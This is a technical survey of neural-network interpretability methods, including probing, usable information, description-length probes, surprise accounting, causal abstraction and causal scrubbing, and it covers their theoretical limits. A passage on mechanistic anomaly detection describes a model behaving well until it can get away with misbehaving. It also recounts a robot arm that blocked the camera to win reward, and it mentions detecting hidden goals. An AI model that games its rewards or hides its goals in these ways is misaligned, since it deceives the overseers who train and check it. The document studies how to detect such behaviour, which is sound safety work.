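People who train probes on a network's layers often hope to find out where the network works something out. Mutual information can't answer this. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, base their argument on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem according to which no calculation can increase the information that data carries about something else. Each layer is a calculation on the one before, so for any property T of the input,

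I(T; input) ≥ I(T; layer 1) ≥ I(T; layer 2) ≥ …

Layer 2 cannot carry more information about T than layer 1, because anyone who can predict T from layer 2 can also predict it from layer 1 by calculating layer 2 first. In the parity circuit, the two coins together carry 1 bit about whether they differ. The output unit also carries 1 bit, so the amount of information is the same before and after the circuit compares the coins, even though that comparison is all the circuit computes.

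Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The inequality then holds in both directions, so BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English rather than BERT. An untrained network would get the same score if it also gave each sentence its own activations.

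Real probes are imperfect, so their results are lower bounds on the information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers who want the mutual information should use the most powerful probe they can train. Researchers had usually preferred simple probes because they worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, but Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the information.

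Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show the weakness of the quantity. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. For identifying parts of speech, they extracted more information from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Basque they extracted 0.06 bits less from BERT than from fastText, although in theory BERT's true value cannot be lower. The shortfall came from training probes on limited data. The experiment therefore partly measured how hard the information was to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define this difficulty properly.

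### Information for a limited reader

A definition was already available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's theory it carries full information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. They therefore fix a family V of readers, such as all linear classifiers, and measure only what the best reader in that family can extract:

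H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) for any reader f in V
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible reader, this measure is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, calculation can increase the amount of usable information. A linear classifier gives each coin in the parity circuit a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability that the coins differ. No choice of weights gives a better average score than answering 50% every time, so the pair carries 0 usable bits for this classifier. The classifier can read the answer directly from the output unit, which carries 1 usable bit. The measure therefore reflects the circuit's calculation, which mutual information does not. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the calculation adds no information and only makes existing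 information easier to use.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently simple families, the error in estimating usable information shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Recent work extends the idea to single examples, scoring each by comparing the probability that the reader assigns to the right answer with and without the input. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this score is negative when the reader would have done better to ignore the input.

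The drawback is that the result depends on the choice of V. The two coins carry 0 bits for a linear reader and 1 bit for a small network with a hidden layer, and both figures are correct. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out more generally that a heavily nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information. For a researcher studying a network, the relevant reader would be the rest of that network, and a probe with freshly trained weights is at best a stand-in for it.

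Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on direction. If a calculation is easy to perform but hard to undo, as in cryptography, the input has far more usable information about the result than the result has about the input. This asymmetry reflects the difficulty of the calculation in each direction, not which variable is the cause. A flagpole's height causes the length of its shadow, but at a fixed angle of the sun, either can be calculated from the other with a single multiplication or division, so usable information doesn't identify the cause. Nor does it solve the problem of the idle copy, since even the simplest reader can extract the full bit from a unit with no connection to the output.

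### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, let the probe be as powerful as one likes and charge for the effort of fitting it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, such as "noun" and "verb". She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Bob can already guess most of the labels, but Alice also has to get the probe to him. The total length is

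bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

One way to calculate the description length is to include the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Another, the online code, needs only ordinary training. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next portion in fewer bits, and retrain on all the labels sent so far, repeating this until every label has been sent. If a probe can learn a pattern from a few examples, the labels take fewer bits to send from an early portion onward.

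Voita and Titov tested the method on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, with two sets of labels. One set contained real parts of speech. For the other, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that a probe could only memorise the labels.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Online code, real labels | Online code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
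| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that ELMo represents random labels better than grammar. Message length ranks them correctly, with fewer bits for the real labels. At layer 1 the accuracies differ by less than six percentage points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits.

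Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation because much of knowing a language is having memorised its words. Their objection is strong if the aim is to measure what an activation contains, but the effort needed to extract the information matters if the aim is to find out whether the network has arranged it in a convenient form.

The method takes more computation, since the online code trains a new probe after each of ten portions. The code length also grows with the amount of data, so a length of 96 kilobits means little unless compared with another length for the same labels. Like usable information, the method depends on the choice of probe, although Voita and Titov found that their conclusions held across ten probe settings. It also measures what can be decoded, as usable information does, so an idle copy would get an excellent score.

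### Total surprise

In both of these approaches, the probe takes no account of the target model's wiring. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, applies similar bookkeeping to the wiring itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to score an explanation by

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left over given the explanation

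The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation. A lower total is better. The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations. If TRUE and FALSE were equally likely for each combination, this behaviour would have 256 bits of surprise.

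| What one has noticed | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.42 bits of surprise. The NOT gates make the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%. With the last observation, one half is exactly the negation of the other, so their OR is always TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves slightly more than that, so a search for large immediate gains would have skipped it, even though the final explanation depends on it.

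This score reasonably allows a lookup table to explain a network that has memorised facts, if no shorter account leaves as little surprise. The score should also handle the idle copy correctly, since mentioning h2 adds bits to the explanation without reducing the surprise.

The Center calls such accounts heuristic explanations. Until someone points out a special interaction between parts of a network, a heuristic explanation may assume there is none. A proof, however, has to allow for the worst case of every incidental interaction, so the Center considers proofs about large networks unrealistic.

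The Center hopes to use these explanations to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. This plan is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Center, discusses it in an interview with Filan (2023) as a possible warning of a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. Neyman (2023) motivates the research in *Heuristic Arguments* with a robot arm that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but instead learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked the same to the people who rewarded it.

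Suppose a second model watches the robot and reports "ball grasped". Researchers explain this report on cases they trust, where the fingers close around the ball and this leads to the report. Later the model makes the same report when the hand is only blocking the camera's view of the ball. The output looks normal, but if the original explanation gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance when the fingers aren't closed, it carries about 10 bits of surprise, and the researchers know to look more closely. This works even if they hadn't thought of the camera trick beforehand, as long as the trusted cases are free of it, because otherwise the explanation would cover the trick too.

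The circuit example was small enough to explain by hand. For real networks, the Center plans to write a generic explanation with many adjustable numbers and tune them to minimize total surprise while the network trains. Someone also has to decide how much surprise to assign to each observation. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit because AND and OR seemed equally likely beforehand, but a trained network with billions of weights has no such obvious starting probabilities. According to the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team later turned to theory for simpler networks with random weights. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director still describes its core agenda as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment, and calls it "an ambitious bet".

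### Measuring information under interventions

One can also keep Shannon's formula and change where the probabilities come from. Ay and Polani's information flow, as O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, state it, replaces the outputs that accompany a value with the outputs that follow when someone sets that value:

flow(U → Y) = Σ p(u) Σ p(y | do(u)) log₂ [ p(y | do(u)) ÷ p*(y) ]

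The sums run over the values u and y, and p*(y) is the average of p(y | do(u)) over the usual values of U.

In the idle copy, setting h2 to either 0 or 1 leaves Y equal to the coin A, so Y is 1 with probability ½. Every fraction is then ½ ÷ ½ = 1, its logarithm is 0, and the flow from h2 is 0 bits. Setting h1 fixes Y, so every fraction with nonzero weight is 1 ÷ ½ = 2 and the flow from h1 is 1 bit. This corrects the mistake of mutual information, which gave both units 1 bit.

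For the parity circuit, the information flow from h1 to Y is 0 bits, the same as the mutual information. Setting h1 to 0 makes Y equal to h2, which is a fair coin, and setting h1 to 1 makes Y the opposite of h2, so Y is 1 with probability 1/2 in either case. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that flow and mutual information are equal when the named factors are independent of everything else that feeds into the output. Unlike the idle copy, where h1 and h2 come from the same coin and setting h2 differs from observing it, the parity circuit gives each unit its own coin, so setting h1 produces the same distribution of Y as observing it.

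Ay and Polani's formula has a variant for this case, in which one also sets the other unit, h2. With h2 held at either value, setting h1 determines Y, and the flow is 1 bit.

| | Idle copy, h1 | Idle copy, h2 | Parity, h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about Y | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about Y once the other unit is known | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Flow to Y | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
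| Flow to Y with the other unit set as well | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Only the last row gives the right answer in all three cases. In the idle copy, observing h2 makes h1 look useless, but setting h2 does not, because h1 still follows the coin whatever value h2 is set to.

Flow still uses the ordinary frequencies of U, so the dormant trigger keeps its low score of 0.0114 bits. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) removes this dependence too. Its measure, effective information, is computed by setting each unit in a layer independently to a random value, with all values equally likely, and measuring how much information these settings carry about the next layer. The trigger gets 1 bit, however rare it is in use, as do the idle copy and the parity circuit. Because the score is for the whole layer, finding out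 that h2 is idle requires randomising one unit at a time.

The backup circuit scores about 0.81 bits, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three times out of four, which limits its output to that much information. Effective information therefore distinguishes the backup circuit from the idle copy, which no score based on their ordinary records can do.

The calculation takes a lot of computing power. Mattsson and colleagues used 10 million random settings for each measurement, and to keep this manageable they shrank images of handwritten digits to 5 by 5 pixels and dropped half of the digits. The random settings also include states the network never reaches on its own. In the backup circuit, h1 and h2 are always equal on real inputs, but half of the random settings make them differ. Those are the only settings on which the backup circuit and the idle copy behave differently, so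 a researcher who excluded them as unrealistic could not tell the two apart.

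## What can be proved about sufficiency, necessity and interventional effect

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Information flow and effective information are averages over many inputs. Often the question is about a single output, such as whether a bank's model would still have approved an applicant if they had had no guarantor. Pearl's probabilities of causation, which are the causal readings of necessity and sufficiency in the brain-scan example, apply to such questions. Necessity is the chance that removing the feature would change the output, given cases where both the feature and the output are present. Sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the output, given cases where neither is present.

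Let A and B be independent fair coins and let Y = A OR B. When A and Y are both 1, setting A to 0 changes Y only if B is 0, which happens half of the time, so the necessity of A is ½. When A and Y are both 0, B must be 0, so setting A to 1 always changes Y, and the sufficiency of A is 1.

| Y | Necessity of A = 1 | Sufficiency of A = 1 | Average effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | ½ | 1 | ½ |
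| A AND B | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| A XOR B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pearl's probabilities distinguish the last two rows, which have the same average effect. In a network, one can measure these probabilities by running the same input once with each value of A.

Watson and colleagues fit these probabilities and several popular explanation methods into one pair of formulas. Let c be any condition on an input, or on how someone produced that input:

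PS(c, y) = P( the output is y | c holds )
PN(c, y) = P( c holds | the output is y )

If we treat c as a rule for predicting y, PS is the rule's precision and PN is its recall. Their meaning depends on the population of inputs, which Watson and colleagues call the context. With ordinary inputs, PS and PN are the predictive readings of sufficiency and necessity. If the context consists of copies of one input with some features kept and the rest replaced, PS is the score that Anchors, a method for finding if-then rules, is designed to keep high.

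Pearl's probabilities need a more unusual context. Half of its cases had both the feature and the output before someone removed the feature, and the other half had neither before someone added the feature. PS then gives Pearl's sufficiency when c is "someone added the feature", and his necessity when c is "someone removed it" and y is the opposite output. Pearl's necessity thus measures how far removing the feature is sufficient for the opposite output. Because the same formula covers both quantities, a reported PS of 0.9 means very little until the researcher describes the context.

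### What to keep and what to change

Suppose the bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (a) and either a guarantor (b) or collateral (c). An applicant has all three, so the model approves. One explanation lists the smallest sets of features that guarantee approval whatever happens to the rest. These are {a, b} and {a, c}. Another lists the smallest sets of features whose loss would flip the decision. These are {a}, the income, and {b, c}, the guarantor and the collateral together.

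Every change on the second list removes at least one member from every set on the first. Losing the income removes a from both {a, b} and {a, c}. Losing the guarantor and the collateral removes b from {a, b} and c from {a, c}. Each set on the first list also shares a member with every change on the second. For example, {a, b} shares a with {a} and b with {b, c}. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues showed in 2020 that this duality is general. Each list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, where a hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection.

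1. If a change leaves some sufficient set untouched, that set still guarantees the output. A change that flips the output must therefore hit every sufficient set.
2. Suppose a group of features hits every sufficient set. The features outside the group then contain no complete sufficient set, so they don't guarantee the output, and some change within the group flips it.

Anyone who has one complete list can therefore work out the other, but the lists may differ enormously in length. If approval depended on 20 requirements and the applicant met each in two ways, there would be 20 minimal changes and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal sufficient sets.

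An experiment by Watson and colleagues shows the same pattern in a trained network. A sentiment model wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was sufficient for that label, and replacing any one of the three with the filler word "plate" flipped it. The pattern fails in another of their examples, where the model labelled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. The word "choose" was sufficient for this label when every other word was replaced with a blank token. By the duality, every flip would have to change "choose", yet replacing only "even" also flipped the label. The duality requires a sufficient set to guarantee the output for all values of the other features, but "choose" guaranteed it only when the other features were blank.

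A weaker result holds when sufficiency and necessity only have to hold on average and within a tolerance. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set share at least one feature if the sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added to it and the tolerance is less than half the distance between the model's output and its average output. If the sets shared no features, keeping everything outside the necessary set would also keep the whole sufficient set. The resulting output would then have to be within the tolerance of both the original output and the average output, which is impossible because the two are more than twice the tolerance apart.

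### Causes that have a spare

In the loan example, each feature acts directly on the output. Parts of a network also act on one another, which makes removal harder to interpret. Suppose h2 is a spare unit that switches on only when h1 is off:

h1 = A, h2 = A AND NOT h1, Y = h1 OR h2

When A is 1, h1 is on, h2 is off and Y is 1. Switching h1 off turns h2 on, so Y stays at 1 and h1 appears irrelevant, even though h1 alone produced Y before the switch. In the earlier backup circuit, both units were active and both contributed to Y.

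Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with this case. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give its current version, in which X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred;
2. some other value of X would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while other variables stay fixed at the values they actually had;
3. no smaller part of X meets the second condition.

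If h2 stays fixed at its actual value of 0, switching off h1 changes Y to 0, so h1 is the cause.

Halpern's definition of an explanation builds on this one. It is relative to a set of situations that the listener considers possible, and its two main clauses are

- sufficiency: in each of these situations, setting X = x would produce the outcome;
- necessity: in each of them where X = x and the outcome both occur, some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of the outcome.

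X must also be minimal, and X = x and the outcome must occur together in at least one of the situations.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the definitions with arsonists who drop matches in a forest. In a simplified version with two arsonists, one match burns down a dry forest, but a wet forest takes two. A listener considers three situations possible: the forest is dry and both drop matches, it is wet and both do, or it is wet and neither does. The explanation of the fire is that both dropped matches, because dropping both burns down the forest in every situation, while dropping only one does not burn down the wet forest if the other arsonist does nothing. In the dry forest neither match was needed on its own, but each satisfies the necessity clause because it belongs to the pair that caused the fire. For a listener who already knows that the forest was dry, either match alone is a complete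 explanation.

The best explanation therefore depends on what the listener doesn't know, even though both clauses are causal. Chockler and Halpern also prove that the necessity clause is redundant for images when the pixels don't influence one another, every combination of pixel values is possible, and some combination would change the label. Under these conditions, any minimal set of pixels that meets the sufficiency clause also meets the necessity clause. The units in a network's successive layers do influence one another, so this proof doesn't extend to circuits.

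### Two Shapley values for one model

Many explanation tools give each feature a share of the output. The most common way to calculate the shares comes from Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. It uses f[S], the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in f[S] when one adds the feature, over all the orders in which one could add the features. With two features,

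share of x₁ = ½ ( f[x₁] − f[∅] ) + ½ ( f[x₁, x₂] − f[x₂] )

As Watson and colleagues point out, f[S] measures the sufficiency of S, so a Shapley value is the average sufficiency that a feature adds.

The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, both average 0, and both are 1 for the input being explained. The observational version fills in a missing feature from inputs that match the kept features, while the interventional version uses all inputs.

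| | f[∅] | f[x₁] | f[x₂] | f[x₁, x₂] | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The whole difference comes from f[x₂]. The observational average is 1 because x₁ is always 1 when x₂ is 1, while the interventional average is 0 because x₁ averages 0 over all inputs.

Terminology varies, and Watson and colleagues call the second version "marginal" and keep "interventional" for a third, which fills in the values that would result from changing the feature in the world. The shares in this third version depend on why the features match. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ at its average of 0, so the shares are 1 and 0, whereas if x₂ causes x₁, they are 0.5 and 0.5.

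Defenders of the observational version call it true to the data. It never evaluates the model on x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, a combination that doesn't exist. It also suits a biologist who wants to know which genes carry information about a disease and doesn't care which of two matching genes the model uses. Defenders of the interventional version call it true to the model. If a bank wants to know whether its model uses an applicant's age, a feature that the model doesn't use should get 0.

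The impossible combinations can matter a great deal. The model g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) gives the same output as f on every real input, because x₁ − x₂ is always 0. Its observational shares are again 0.5 and 0.5, but its interventional shares are g[x₁] = 1 + 10 = 11 and g[x₂] = 0 − 10 = −10. These are an odd explanation of an output of 1, but they correctly show that g's output would change sharply if the two features ever differed, which no observational calculation can show. The interventional version is the better choice for finding out what a network might do in new circumstances.

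### What an attribution leaves open

Even the interventional Shapley value doesn't show how a model's output changes when a feature changes a little. Suppose two models have a single feature x, spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the input is x = 1. One model outputs x, and the other outputs 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. Both output 1 for this input and average 0, so the Shapley value of x is 1 − 0 = 1 for both. But if x falls to 0.6, the first model's output falls to 0.6 while the second's stays at 1.

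*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version for all complete and linear methods. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average, and linear if the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. Shapley values have both properties. Someone who sees only the attributions may want to decide between two ways the output could respond to a feature near its current value, such as "not at all" and "steeply". The theorem implies that, for any such pair, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For example, a rule that detects 70% of steep models may also misclassify 70% of flat ones as steep.

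In the single-feature case, this happens because the share depends on the model's average, which depends on its behaviour far from the input. One can adjust that distant behaviour to produce any share without changing the behaviour nearby. The result is about the worst case, so attributions may do better on the models people train in practice. But they don't guarantee a correct answer to a user who wants to know whether a patient's eligibility for a trial depends on some criterion. The user could settle that by running the model again with the criterion changed.

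### Testing a circuit by swapping activations

A circuit is a claim about a whole procedure, so testing it takes more than one number per feature. The theory of causal abstraction treats the proposed procedure as a small program and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the program does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, measure this with interchange interventions:

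1. Write the hypothesis as a program with named intermediate variables.
2. Match each variable to a part of the network.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, and run the program and the network on both.
4. Run the program on the base again, but give one variable the value it had on the source. Do the same with the matching part of the network.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the program agree. If it is 100% over all pairs of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to that variable.

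Geiger and colleagues give a network with two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1:

h1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, h2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, Y = 1 if h1 + h2 > 1, otherwise 0

When both inputs are 1, the sum is 1.05 and Y is 1. On the other three inputs the sum is at most 0.55 and Y is 0, so the network computes AND. The natural hypothesis is that h1 carries p, h2 carries q, and the output combines them. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing h1 in the base run with its value from the source run. The hypothesized program now has p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it outputs 1. The network has h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so it outputs 0.

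Swapping each of two units across 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests. The network matches the program in 26 (81.25%). Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on one such swap, and this single update raised the match rate to 100% without changing any of the network's four ordinary outputs.

The failure shows that the hypothesis is slightly wrong, even if it could never happen in use because no real input produces h1 = 0.45 together with h2 = 0.5. Each unit carries a trace of the other's input, and without these two traces of 0.05 the sum would never exceed 1.

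Causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research published in 2022, also swaps activations, but only in the network. For each unit, the researcher looks for another input on which the hypothesis gives the unit the same value, and copies the unit's activation from that input. Parts that the hypothesis leaves out receive activations from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. In the AND network, the output stays the same only a quarter of the time for (1, 1) but always for the other three inputs, which again averages 81.25%.

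In the parity circuit, where h1 = A, h2 = B and Y = h1 XOR h2, a false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing but fail under interchange interventions. Suppose the hypothesis is that each unit carries both coins, and that the output is the XOR of coin B, read from h1, and coin A, read from h2. Causal scrubbing then requires a replacement input to match both coins, so the only permitted replacement is the original input. The output therefore never changes, and the hypothesis passes. In an interchange intervention, the researcher can take h2 from another input, with coins A′ and B′. The hypothesised program then outputs B XOR A′, while the network outputs A XOR B′. These agree only half of the time, so the hypothesis fails.

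Causal scrubbing can therefore miss hypotheses that claim too much. In other respects it can be stricter than ordinary swaps. When a unit influences the output along several routes, the method can use a different replacement for each route, producing combinations that ordinary swaps can't. This can make the number of calculations grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Causal scrubbing also compares averages, so errors can cancel. In the parity circuit, testing the claim that neither unit matters leaves the average output unchanged at ½, although half of the individual outputs are wrong. Comparing the model's error rate instead of its output would reveal the mistake.

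### Too many explanations pass

A variable may be spread over a whole layer rather than held in one unit, so researchers usually look for it with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap the value of one new coordinate and convert the result back into activations. In most work the map is linear, roughly a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be linear.

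Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
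- the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can assign it whatever values the algorithm's variables would have. After a swap, the map can translate the new combination of values into an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The third condition ensures that such an activation exists. The map therefore computes the algorithm's result, and the network only has to convert the activation into the matching output.

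A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps and scored them on held-out examples. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. With a complicated map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for a sensible algorithm, although they can't do the task. On a task about whether two pairs of inputs match, random networks scored over 80%. But one algorithm for the matching task stayed at about 50% even with a complicated map, apparently because the map was still too weak.

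Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found too many explanations even with simple mappings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly when cut out and run alone. Each circuit's units could be consistently labelled as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. They also tested only two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

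Most of these explanations contradict one another. XOR can mean "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and a network that computes one of these step by step is not computing the other. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the sparsest circuit still didn't identify a unique explanation.

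XOR has only four inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. In line with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, although only up to four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so we don't know how far the problem extends there.

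### Restrictions, assumptions and error bars

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, which works well in their experiments. For the largest language model they tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and the score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But a linear map can find only what the network stores linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks store some things in other ways. A similar debate about powerful probes never produced an agreed answer, as Sutter and colleagues point out. One proposal from that debate, penalizing complexity, looks promising here too, because simpler and simpler maps succeeded as training went on.

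Méloux and colleagues consider whether we should require an explanation to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network give the same predictions for every intervention that anyone will carry out, an engineer can use either. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to control a known behaviour, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a hidden goal exists, since one explanation may include the goal and the other may not.

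Another reply is to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow this idea from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect has to state the conditions under which its data would reveal that effect. For example, a researcher who swaps activations usually assumes that the swap doesn't trigger a dormant pathway that plays no part in normal operation. If it does, the output changes because of that pathway and not because of the mechanism being studied.

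Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers offered a good score on a measure such as faithfulness in place of an argument for their assumptions, and three more partly did so. Lin and Liu would require authors to name their assumptions, test at least one and explain what follows if it fails. They also report that none of 30 papers in a second audit had a dedicated section. That is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which could hardly show whether a paper had one.

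Error bars address a simpler problem. Researchers often run some thousands of swaps and report a single percentage. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the percentage as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. With n randomly chosen tests fixed in advance, the true figure lies within

√( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n )

of the estimate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence this is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed 97% supports a claim of at least 92.7%. The formula fails if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a good moment, so Asiaee also gives bounds that remain valid under constant checking. Others allow the researcher to concentrate on likely failures and correct for this by weighting the results.

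The stated distribution matters a lot. Asiaee cut a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256. The reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but readers who saw only the first would get a very different impression.

Asiaee states that the bounds concern estimation and can't show that an explanation captures the right causal structure. For example, he tested five circuits for the sentence-completion task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The circuits had between 3 and 13 attention heads. Restoring any one of them in a corrupted run recovered at least 95% of the normal behaviour, with 95% confidence for each circuit. The bounds give no reason to prefer one of the five. A guarantee about an average also allows rare exceptions,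 such as the dormant trigger.

### The complete record

The objection that Woodward's account would favour a full list of weights also applies to these tests. If the "program" is a complete record of the network's calculations, its variables are the network's own, so every interchange intervention has the same result in both and no alignment map is needed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the record of a network's computation on an input the straightforward explanation. They accept that it is valid. It refers to real parts of the model, follows an unbroken causal chain and makes claims that one can test. Their answer is that validity only admits an explanation to the contest, and that explanatory virtues then decide which is better. They draw these virtues from the philosophy of science and consider three of them the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness,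 which is success in predicting new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would improve

log P(data | E) − complexity of E

In an example adapted from the physicist David Deutsch, a Greek myth explains winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter. The myth would work just as well with any other goddess, but the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be swapped out of the scientific explanation in the same way.

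Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that the complete record fails on all three. It compresses nothing, it predicts nothing new, and slightly changing a single weight usually has little effect on the model's performance. The objection about prediction holds for the record of one input, but not for the weights, from which one can calculate the output for every input. The case against the weights rests mainly on simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to define simplicity for interpretability is an open question. One can measure it by the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently.

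Some researchers see the most promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove mathematically that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. An explanation that is a complete record of what the model does corresponds to the brute-force proof, which runs the model on every input. For a model that takes two numbers from 1 to 1,000, this takes a million runs and gives the exact accuracy. If an explanation showed that the model processes each number separately, 2,000 checks might be enough, though the guarantee might be somewhat looser. Compact proofs therefore make the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity measurable, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

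## Experiments separating what a network contains from what it uses

To find out whether the informational and causal definitions lead to different conclusions about a trained network, researchers have to test the same part of it in two ways, usually with a probe and then with an ablation or a swap. The results often differ. Some activations hold information that the network doesn't use at that point, and others affect the output when ablated or swapped, although a probe finds little in them.

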